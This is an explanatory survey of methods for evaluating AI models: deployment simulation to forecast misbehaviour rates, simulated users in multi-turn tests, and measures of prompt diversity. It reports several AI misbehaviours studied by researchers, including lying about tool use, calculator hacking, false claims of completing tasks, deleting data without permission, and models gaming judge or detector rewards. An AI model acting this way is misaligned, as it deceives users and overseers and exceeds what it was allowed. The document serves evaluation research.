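The earlier figures of 92% and 54% for predicting the direction of a change are based on few cases. Simulation was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold, and the selected prompts were right in seven. Three of the selected prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so they gave no direction. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the selected prompts in 16. Simulation does have an advantage for large changes, but a less dramatic one than the percentages suggest. It also covers misbehaviour for which OpenAI has no selected prompts. Across every kind of misbehaviour the researchers tracked, simulation got the direction of the larger changes right 84% of the time.

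Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates over 60 forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling from 1 to 2 counts the same as a doubling from 100 to 200. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

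However, a high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. A forecast that only puts the rare ones low and the common ones high will correlate well. The simplest such forecast is that every rate will stay the same as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error on their preregistered measure was no lower (p = 0.66).

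Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Rate with the previous model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools, which couldn't have been predicted from the old rate. But its estimate for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change that much.

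Simulation did better against rates estimated from the selected prompts, and was closer for six of nine kinds of forbidden content. The p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence, because Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. The forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release had no statistically clear advantage over either alternative.

### Where the errors come from

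A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations. Call the rate in this simulation the replay rate. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / actual rate)

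The forecast and the replay rate come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so the first ratio measures the effect of the prefixes. The replay rate and the actual rate come from the same model and the same users' conversations, so the second ratio measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel, which would make the forecast right by luck. For example, if old prefixes double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast equals the actual rate.

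For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that produced the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT and which they have since changed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix errors caused by its own software, unlike errors caused by changes in users' behaviour.

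The results also depend on which conversations the prefixes come from. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore help, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median environment error, measured on GPT-5.5, was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. The company now compares one simulation with another, so that any distortion common to both cancels out. It could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. It also used a lenient test to decide which changes were real. The system card lists four changes, but with 20 kinds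 of misbehaviour, the test could flag about two by chance.

### Whether the prompts look like a test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell simulated conversations from real ones by asking it to classify complete conversations as real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Two other measures, based on signs of suspicion in the target model's own reasoning, gave similar results.

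The traditional tests in this comparison were coding problems, exam questions and artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. These tests did not include OpenAI's selected prompts, which also come from real conversations. The result therefore supports using real messages, whether or not the tester selects them.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests. If a tester replays the task months later, the files will have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be worse, because the model might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

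Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. These were separate from the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The simulating model had four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical request could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
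- a database of responses that tools had given in other tasks
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same task, in random order, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that could see no difference would pick it 50% of the time. This judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger one might notice more. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, using that model as the judge, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

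The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that it would take seriously unwelcome actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. Some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was not a pure forecast. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

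### Public logs in place of private ones

Because outside researchers can't obtain a company's recent conversations, Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could take their place. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave in real use. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given type of misbehaviour less often, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

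That is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. The replies still revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real-world one. Errors were far larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, such as false claims to have completed a task.

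Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, because companies hide it, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to recognise without it. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the judge, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

Public logs also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag the replies it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which tests for high-stakes misbehaviour in entirely artificial scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores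 mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### What logs leave out

Privacy rules exclude some conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it train on their data, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If people keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the forecasts miss those questions. Publishing logs also creates a privacy risk. Zhao and colleagues automatically removed names, phone numbers and similar details from WildChat and scrambled the IP addresses, but they acknowledge that someone could still link one user's conversations to each other.

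Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. The four GPT-5 models were similar enough for old prefixes to work reasonably well. Williams and colleagues caution that this is no evidence of how well old prefixes would work for a release that adds, say, a new kind of tool.

Rare failures are the hardest to find by sampling real conversations. A failure must occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its own experiments at one in 200,000 messages.

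One remedy is to select risky conversations and then correct for the selection. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern weapons, and that a model fails in one in 5,000 of these. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,000 about weapons and would probably contain no weapons-related failure. If the tester instead draws 50,000 conversations about weapons, about ten failures should appear. Multiplying that failure rate by the 1% share gives an estimate of one weapons-related failure per 500,000 conversations. The tester must know how common the subject is in real use, and the method misses failures on subjects that nobody thought risky.

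Another approach changes the model instead of the prompts. Pernice and Aranguri used mixtures of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a less safe variant in which harmful behaviour is common to estimate how often the original model misbehaves. This took 30 times fewer runs than simple sampling would need.

Deployment simulation also stops after one reply, because the next message in the log responds to what the old model wrote and may make no sense after the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But some faults, such as gradually giving in to a user who is wrong, develop over several of the new model's own replies, so testing a single reply can't reveal them.

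## Generating conversations with a simulated user

To test a model over several replies, a tester could write all the user's messages in advance, but, as with a log, the next message may not fit the model's reply. Suppose a script for a shop's customer service assistant contains two messages, "I need to return some boots" and "The order number is 1182". The script works if the target model asks for the order number, but if it asks what is wrong with the boots, the second message doesn't answer the question, and the rest of the conversation tests how the model responds to a non sequitur. The tester could write messages that fit almost any reply, such as "Can you make that shorter?", but these reveal little about how the model handles a misunderstanding. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) note in *SimulatorArena* that pre-written user messages lead to unnatural, shallow conversations.

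Many testers have a second language model, the simulated user, write each message after reading the target model's latest reply. Bloom's rollout stage and Petri both work this way.

### How the loop works

A typical test of this kind has five elements:

1. *Goal.* The tester describes what the user wants, such as returning a pair of boots.
2. *Profile.* The tester describes what the user knows and how the user writes, for example in short messages with typing mistakes.
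3. *Hidden information.* The simulated user receives facts that the target model doesn't have, such as the order number. Without them, the target model could finish the task without talking to the user.
4. *Next turn.* The simulated user writes a message based on the goal, the profile, the hidden information and the conversation so far. The target model sees only the conversation and its own instructions and tools, and replies.
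5. *Stopping rule.* The fourth step repeats until the simulated user writes a special end marker or the conversation reaches a maximum length. A judge then scores the result.

The amount of detail in the goal affects how a simulated user behaves. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that they couldn't steer a simulated user towards the task they wanted to test without giving it a goal, but that it repeated the goal back if they described it completely. They settled on a one-line summary of what the user wanted, which left the wording and order of the details to the model.

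### A user who says too much

Suppose order 1182 contains a brown pair of boots and a black pair, and the customer wants to return only the brown pair. A real customer might write "hi, need to return some boots". The assistant should look up the order, find the two pairs and ask which one the customer means. If it returns both, it fails the test.

An over-helpful simulated user might instead open by asking to return the brown boots from order 1182, keep the black pair and have the refund put on a gift card. The careless assistant would then pass too, so the tester could no longer learn from this conversation whether the assistant asks before it acts, which was the purpose of the test.

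Real tests produce similar conversations. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, gives the target model a company's policies and a database of orders or flights, then checks the database at the end to see whether the agent made the right changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people and language models play the same τ-bench customers. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Over eight turns, the person typed just a name and postcode when asked, tried a user ID after the agent failed to find the account, and answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o played the same customer in complete, cheerful sentences and finished in three turns. Its last message restated the item, the order number and the refund method, and thanked the agent.

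### Prompting an assistant model to play the user

The usual way to build a simulated user is to instruct an ordinary chat model to act as one. This is quick and works for almost any task, but developers trained these models to be helpful assistants, and some of that behaviour carries over when the models play users.

Naous and colleagues tested how firmly models stay in the user's role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the target model replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in 61% of trials. It was also bad at ending conversations where real users had ended them. Its F1 score on this task was 1.4, and the best of the four prompted models scored 15.3, where 100 means that every predicted ending is right and none is missed.

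Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a framework called realsim to compare simulated users with real ones in more detail. They chose 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-1M. In each conversation, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks cover 16 domains, from cybersecurity to songwriting. The researchers summarised each task in a sentence and had seven simulated users attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They then compared the simulated conversations with the real ones along eight dimensions: length, language, errors, intent, feedback, emotion, the personal details users disclose and the knowledge they show.

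Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulated users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most of the simulated users also made fewer language errors, gave much more praise and revealed more about their lives than real users did. Adding a persona to suit the task, such as a person newly diagnosed with diabetes, moved the mix of personal details further from that of real users for all three models tested this way.

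Because realsim compares whole sets of conversations, it can reveal faults that no single conversation shows. For example, it is plausible for one user to thank the assistant warmly, but not for a thousand users to all do so.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for customer service. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task, and had 31 models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four cover the user's behaviour: communication style, how they share information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, and the ratings those users gave it.

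Each behaviour score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If this share is *M* for the model and *H* for people, the measure contributes

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek's largest shortfall was in communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. Many of the measures only match words, so "instead" counts as a change of strategy wherever it appears. The participants were also paid to play customers and were not returning a real air purifier. Still, some differences are too large for these problems to explain. For example, 29.0% of people's messages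 had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

Newer models have the same problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two recent models prompted to play users revealed 70% to 77%. Gul, Laban and colleagues also tested simulated conversations with three programs that detect machine-written text. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, only 10.2% of conversations passed as human-written on at least one of them.

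Telling the model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The model also showed emotion less often, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

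### How much easier the test becomes

Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The researchers call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customers volunteer everything, put up with mistakes and never lose patience.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer service tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated users, so the choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of target model. A judge also checked whether each simulated user followed its instructions, one of which was to wait for the agent to ask before giving information. Breaking this rule was by far the most common fault. One simulated user opened with "I'm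 John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." But the agent's pass rate was on average 4 percentage points lower in conversations with this fault than in those without it, so volunteering information may account for less of the difference in scores than one would expect.

The fault may be more common in harder tasks, so this was not a controlled experiment. GPT-5.5 may also be careful enough to ask for whatever it needs, and so gain little from a talkative user. In the boots example, only the careless assistant benefits. If that holds generally, over-helpful users mostly raise the scores of weaker models and make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

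Early disclosure also lets the agent pass while doing less of the work that the task was designed to test. Among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions when the user had volunteered information. You therefore can't tell from the score whether the simulated user behaved properly. In the telecoms tasks, the agent passed 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

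Simulated users can also change the kinds of mistakes that agents make. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that agents gave wrong or incomplete information in 31.4% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% for different groups of people. With some groups, agents took the right action but got the details wrong more often than they did with simulated users. This happened most often with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation might fix the wrong problem and miss that the agent serves some customers worse than others.

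If a tester asks the simulated user to rate the agent, the ratings are too generous. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model to simulate users rather than instructing an assistant to act like one. They used about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat, and GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each. The model learned to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to write a marker when the conversation was over. A conversation with three user messages therefore gave four training examples. They started from a base model because models already trained as assistants learned the user's role less well.

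The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, has only 8 billion parameters, but it simulated users better than GPT-4o on all six measures. It scored 63.5 for ending conversations at the right point and stayed in the user's role in 94% of trials. It also made the test harder. As the target model, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks with another copy of GPT-4o as the user, but 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

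Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but part of the drop probably comes from faults in the simulated user. A target model can't solve a problem that isn't fully stated, and UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as forbidding a built-in function.

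Later work supports this doubt. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 61% of tasks with people but only 22% with UserLM. An analysis attributed 75% of the failures with UserLM to the user, compared with 21% of the failures with people. Excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment, the agent's success rate was 75% with people and 70% with UserLM.

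Findings also differ on how realistic UserLM-8b is. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it was the closest to real users overall. On Zhou and colleagues' index, it scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It used nearly twice as many names and numbers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The most likely reason for the difference is the training data. Many of realsim's conversations come from WildChat, which UserLM-8b was trained on, whereas τ-bench customers have detailed instructions and a database record to match. Liu and colleagues also followed its developers' advice and rejected messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which kept it brief.

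### Reinforcement learning and its exploits

Training on real messages makes a model sound like a user, but doesn't reliably make it stick to its task. Several groups have tried to improve simulated users with reinforcement learning, and the results depend heavily on the reward.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded consistency. Simulated patients who are supposed to be depressed, for example, sometimes cheer up after one kind remark. The researchers defined three measures, each scored by a judge model:

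- the share of the user's lines that fit the persona
- the share that contradict none of the user's earlier lines
- how often questions about the persona, answered from the conversation so far, get the right answer

Training on these measures cut inconsistency by more than 55% for a simulated patient, student and chat partner, but did not necessarily make them more realistic. A simulated patient who answered every question with "I feel depressed" would score very well on the first two measures, while real people sometimes contradict themselves or cheer up.

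Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation and rewarded it for similarity to what the person had really said. A judge compared the two lines and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the same information. When the model could reason before replying, its average reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2, but its replies became absurd. It wrote very long messages, repeated earlier lines word for word, reaffirmed details for no reason and listed several possible replies in brackets so that one might match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model found others.

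As an independent check, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the real replies, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. It fell from −3.56 before training to −10.2 after, so the model became far worse at predicting people while its reward went up. In a blind comparison, human raters never preferred replies from the models trained with a judge to real ones. The judge was as small as the model being trained, and the tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

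Rewarding the model directly for giving the real replies a high probability worked much better. That measure rose to −1.24, and raters preferred the model's reply to the real one 49.75% of the time (50% would mean no preference). Only two people rated the replies. The conversations were also between people, so the result may not carry over to chats with an assistant.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a judge a real user's reply beside the model's and asked which one the real user had written. The judge answered on a scale from 1 (certainly the real one) to 7 (certainly the model's). In early runs the model learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones, so the researchers stopped rewarding scores above 5 and penalised replies much longer or shorter than the real one. People who took the same test picked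 the trained model's reply 50% of the time on Reddit discussions and 57% of the time on chats. Because 57% is better than chance, the model may still have been exaggerating what people expect a human to sound like. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that a chat assistant trained to sound human severely exploited a similar reward.

Gul and colleagues tried to reward realism and accuracy together. Their reward for a whole conversation is

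quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

*Quality* is 0 if the simulated user copies out its task, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise, so any of these faults makes the whole reward 0. *Coverage* is the share of the task's details that the user conveys. The user sees only a vague version of the task, so it can't get a full score by paraphrasing. *Termination* adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying every detail and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too soon. *Naturalness* is 1 if a small detector classifies the user's messages as written by a real person.

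In early experiments the detector stayed the same throughout training. The simulated user learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The researchers then retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulated user's latest conversations, so that a trick stopped working once it became common. They compared several versions:

| Training | Fooled at least one of three detectors | Average score from a detector trained on that model | Valid conversations |
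|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 20.7% |
| Judge rates naturalness | 14.0% | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| Judge compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0 | 7.0% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% | 0.8 | 7.8% |
| Retrained detector (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 80.2% |

All versions between the first and last rows were trained on real messages and then with reinforcement learning. A valid conversation passes the quality check, ends with the marker, covers at least 80% of the details and fools at least one detector. The best earlier simulated user produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time.

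Three of the rewards for naturalness made the simulated user less natural than it was without any such reward. Reinforcement learning made the successful version, UserLM-2.0, much better at its task but left it with habits that are easier to spot, which the headline figure doesn't show. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average score of 9.4, down from 25.3 before reinforcement learning. UserLM-2.0 also struggles with complicated requests, and only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when the task had seven details to convey.

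### Stopping too soon and other errors

A simulated user can spoil a test by ending the conversation too early or leaving out a requirement. *τ²-Bench* (2025) lists 20 errors by simulated shop customers. In three of them, the customer confirmed a transaction and ended the conversation before the agent could carry it out. In four, the customer didn't mention a requirement, such as wanting another colour if the first was unavailable. These two kinds made up most of the errors that could decide whether the agent passed. The most common kind, breaking the rules for formatting a turn, usually did no harm.

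Other studies have found similar problems. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025), 21% of the simulated users' failures to follow the goal came from stopping too early or never stopping, 33% from forgetting or confusing parts of the goal, and 23% from contradicting it. Tasks with several steps give more chances for error. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who should try to book for Thursday if Wednesday is full, but skips to Friday. The agent makes the booking the user asked for, and the judge marks it as wrong.

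A fixed limit on length prevents endless conversations but can hide that a simulated user is bad at judging when to stop. Liu and colleagues made every simulated user continue to at least the fourth turn and cut it off after the tenth. GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona averaged 7.01 turns, exactly the same as real users. This match is weak evidence that it would stop when real users do, because the rule forced the average to lie between 4 and 10.

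Testers can check for such errors before they count a result. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, screens each conversation for five kinds of user error that would make the score meaningless, including hanging up early, withholding information the agent needs and repeating a request the agent has already fulfilled. A check like this catches users who make a task impossible, but testers need a separate check, like Jain and Sandhu's, to catch users who make it too easy.

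### Where simulated users work well

Errors that decide the outcome can be rare. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated user made a mistake that could have prevented a competent agent from succeeding. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that four of 312 reviewed replies from a simulated user were wrong. When different models played the user, GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points. In AppWorld-UL, the agent can finish a task without consulting the user, so the user has fewer chances to volunteer information than in τ-bench.

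The best evidence for simulated users comes from Dou and colleagues. They paid 107 people to hold conversations with nine models and rate each model from 1 to 10. Of the 909 conversations, 450 were about maths problems and 459 were about writing a document. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the models from the simulated conversations. For each task, the researchers grouped the conversations by model and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups, and calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and human ratings.

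With basic instructions, the correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The researchers then gave the simulated user a profile of the real person, based on their conversation. It could include what the person knew, what they wanted in the document, and dozens of habits such as message length and how they gave feedback. With the best profile for each task, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulated user's average message about maths shrank from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real people.

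The rater was also a model, so even a perfect simulated user would not have reached a correlation of 1. When the rater scored the real conversations, its scores correlated with people's ratings of the interaction at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. The maths result is therefore close to the highest this method allows.

These profiles helped, while the personas in Liu and colleagues' study made simulated users less realistic in what they disclosed. One difference is that Dou and colleagues' profiles described how particular real people wrote, whereas Liu and colleagues' personas were characters a model invented to suit the task. More detail didn't always help. For maths, a profile of how the person interacted worked better than one that also covered their knowledge and writing style, and GPT-4o followed fewer of the interaction habits when the profile contained more information.

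The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Each profile came from the conversation that the researchers wanted to reproduce, so it could reflect how well that conversation went. For example, a user who had a bad tutor might be described as someone who often complains. Someone testing a new product has no such conversations and would have to use profiles of other people.

A correlation also measures only whether the models rank in a similar order, so simulated users could rank models correctly and still make all of them look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Cost is the main reason not to use people for everything. In Dou and colleagues' study, a conversation about maths cost $5.33 with a person and 9 cents with the profiled simulated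 user.

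## Measuring how varied a set of prompts is

A set of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs, too many for a tester to compare by eye. Researchers have devised dozens of measures that express a set's variety as a single number. These measures count different things, so two of them can rank the same sets in opposite orders.

Take two sets of four arithmetic prompts. The first set tells one subtraction as four stories:

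- "Tom had 12 apples and ate 5. How many are left?"
- "A bus with 12 passengers drops off 5. How many stay aboard?"
- "Out of 12 candles, 5 went dark. Count those still burning."
- "Mina's library lends 5 of its 12 maps. What remains?"

The first set of prompts consists of stories that have little wording in common but all require calculating 12 − 5. The second consists of "Find the sum of 12 and 5" and the same sentence with "sum" replaced by "product", "average" or "difference". These four prompts differ by one word but require four different calculations.

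### Wording

The simplest measure, *distinct-n*, is the share of word sequences of a given length that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

The four stories contain 40 pairs of neighbouring words, 38 of them distinct, so their distinct-2 is 0.95. The second set contains 24 pairs, 12 of them distinct, so its distinct-2 is 0.50. By this measure the stories are almost twice as varied, although a target model that can subtract will probably pass all four. A generator that only swaps names and objects can therefore get a high score.

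*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a score that translation researchers use to compare a translation with a reference. BLEU is based on the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in the reference. For a set of N prompts, each prompt takes a turn as the text, with the others as references:

self-BLEU = (1 / N) × Σ BLEU(prompt i, all the other prompts)

A low value means the prompts are varied. Computing time grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the measure is impractical for large collections (*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, 2021).

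Reordering a sentence breaks up the word sequences that self-BLEU compares, so reworded sentences can score as varied even when they mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In one set, all four sentences say that the couple walks the dog in the park, in a different order each time. The other set includes a sentence in which the couple leaves the dog behind. The reworded set scored higher on diversity, measured as 1 minus self-BLEU (0.593 against 0.486).

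The *compression ratio* uses an ordinary file-compression program such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence:

compression ratio = size of the original text / size of the compressed text

Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio of original to compressed size means low variety. The ratio takes seconds to calculate, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that it correlated strongly with most slower measures of wording. But gzip looks for repeats only in the preceding 32 kilobytes, which is about 50 prompts of 100 words each. If two identical prompts are 500 places apart, gzip treats the second as new text, so sorting the prompts can change the ratio.

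### Distance between embeddings

To compare meanings, testers convert each prompt to an embedding. The distance between two prompts, *d*, is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The most common measure averages this over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), over all pairs i < j

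Another measure, also called the Chamfer distance, looks only at each prompt's closest neighbour:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1 / N) × Σ (smallest d(i, j) for each prompt i)

Repetition barely lowers the mean pairwise distance once a set contains more than a few scenarios. Suppose 100 prompts consist of ten unrelated scenarios with ten exact copies of each. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,500 join prompts from different scenarios and have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.91. A hundred unrelated prompts would score 1.

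The nearest-neighbour distance detects the copies but doesn't show how many scenarios there are. It is 0 whenever every prompt has an exact duplicate, whether the set contains 50 scenarios or one.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a solution from ecology. Ecologists express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. If ten species are equally common, the number is 10, and if one of them makes up nearly the whole population, it is close to 1. The Vendi Score applies the same idea to items that can be partly alike. It takes three steps:

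1. Compute the similarity of every pair of prompts and put the values in an N × N table, K, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself.
2. Divide the table by N and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among independent directions.
3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is highest when they are all equal, and take its exponential:

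Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four unrelated prompts each contribute an eigenvalue of 1/4. If the four prompts instead form two pairs, with similarity *s* inside each pair and 0 across pairs, each pair contributes the eigenvalues (1 + s)/4 and (1 − s)/4.

| Four prompts | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Two pairs of exact duplicates | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
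| Two pairs, similarity 0.9 inside each | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 2.44 |

In the last row, the entropy is −2 × (0.475 log 0.475 + 0.025 log 0.025) = 0.892, and exp(0.892) = 2.44. The small differences within each pair add a little to the result, but much less than two extra prompts would.

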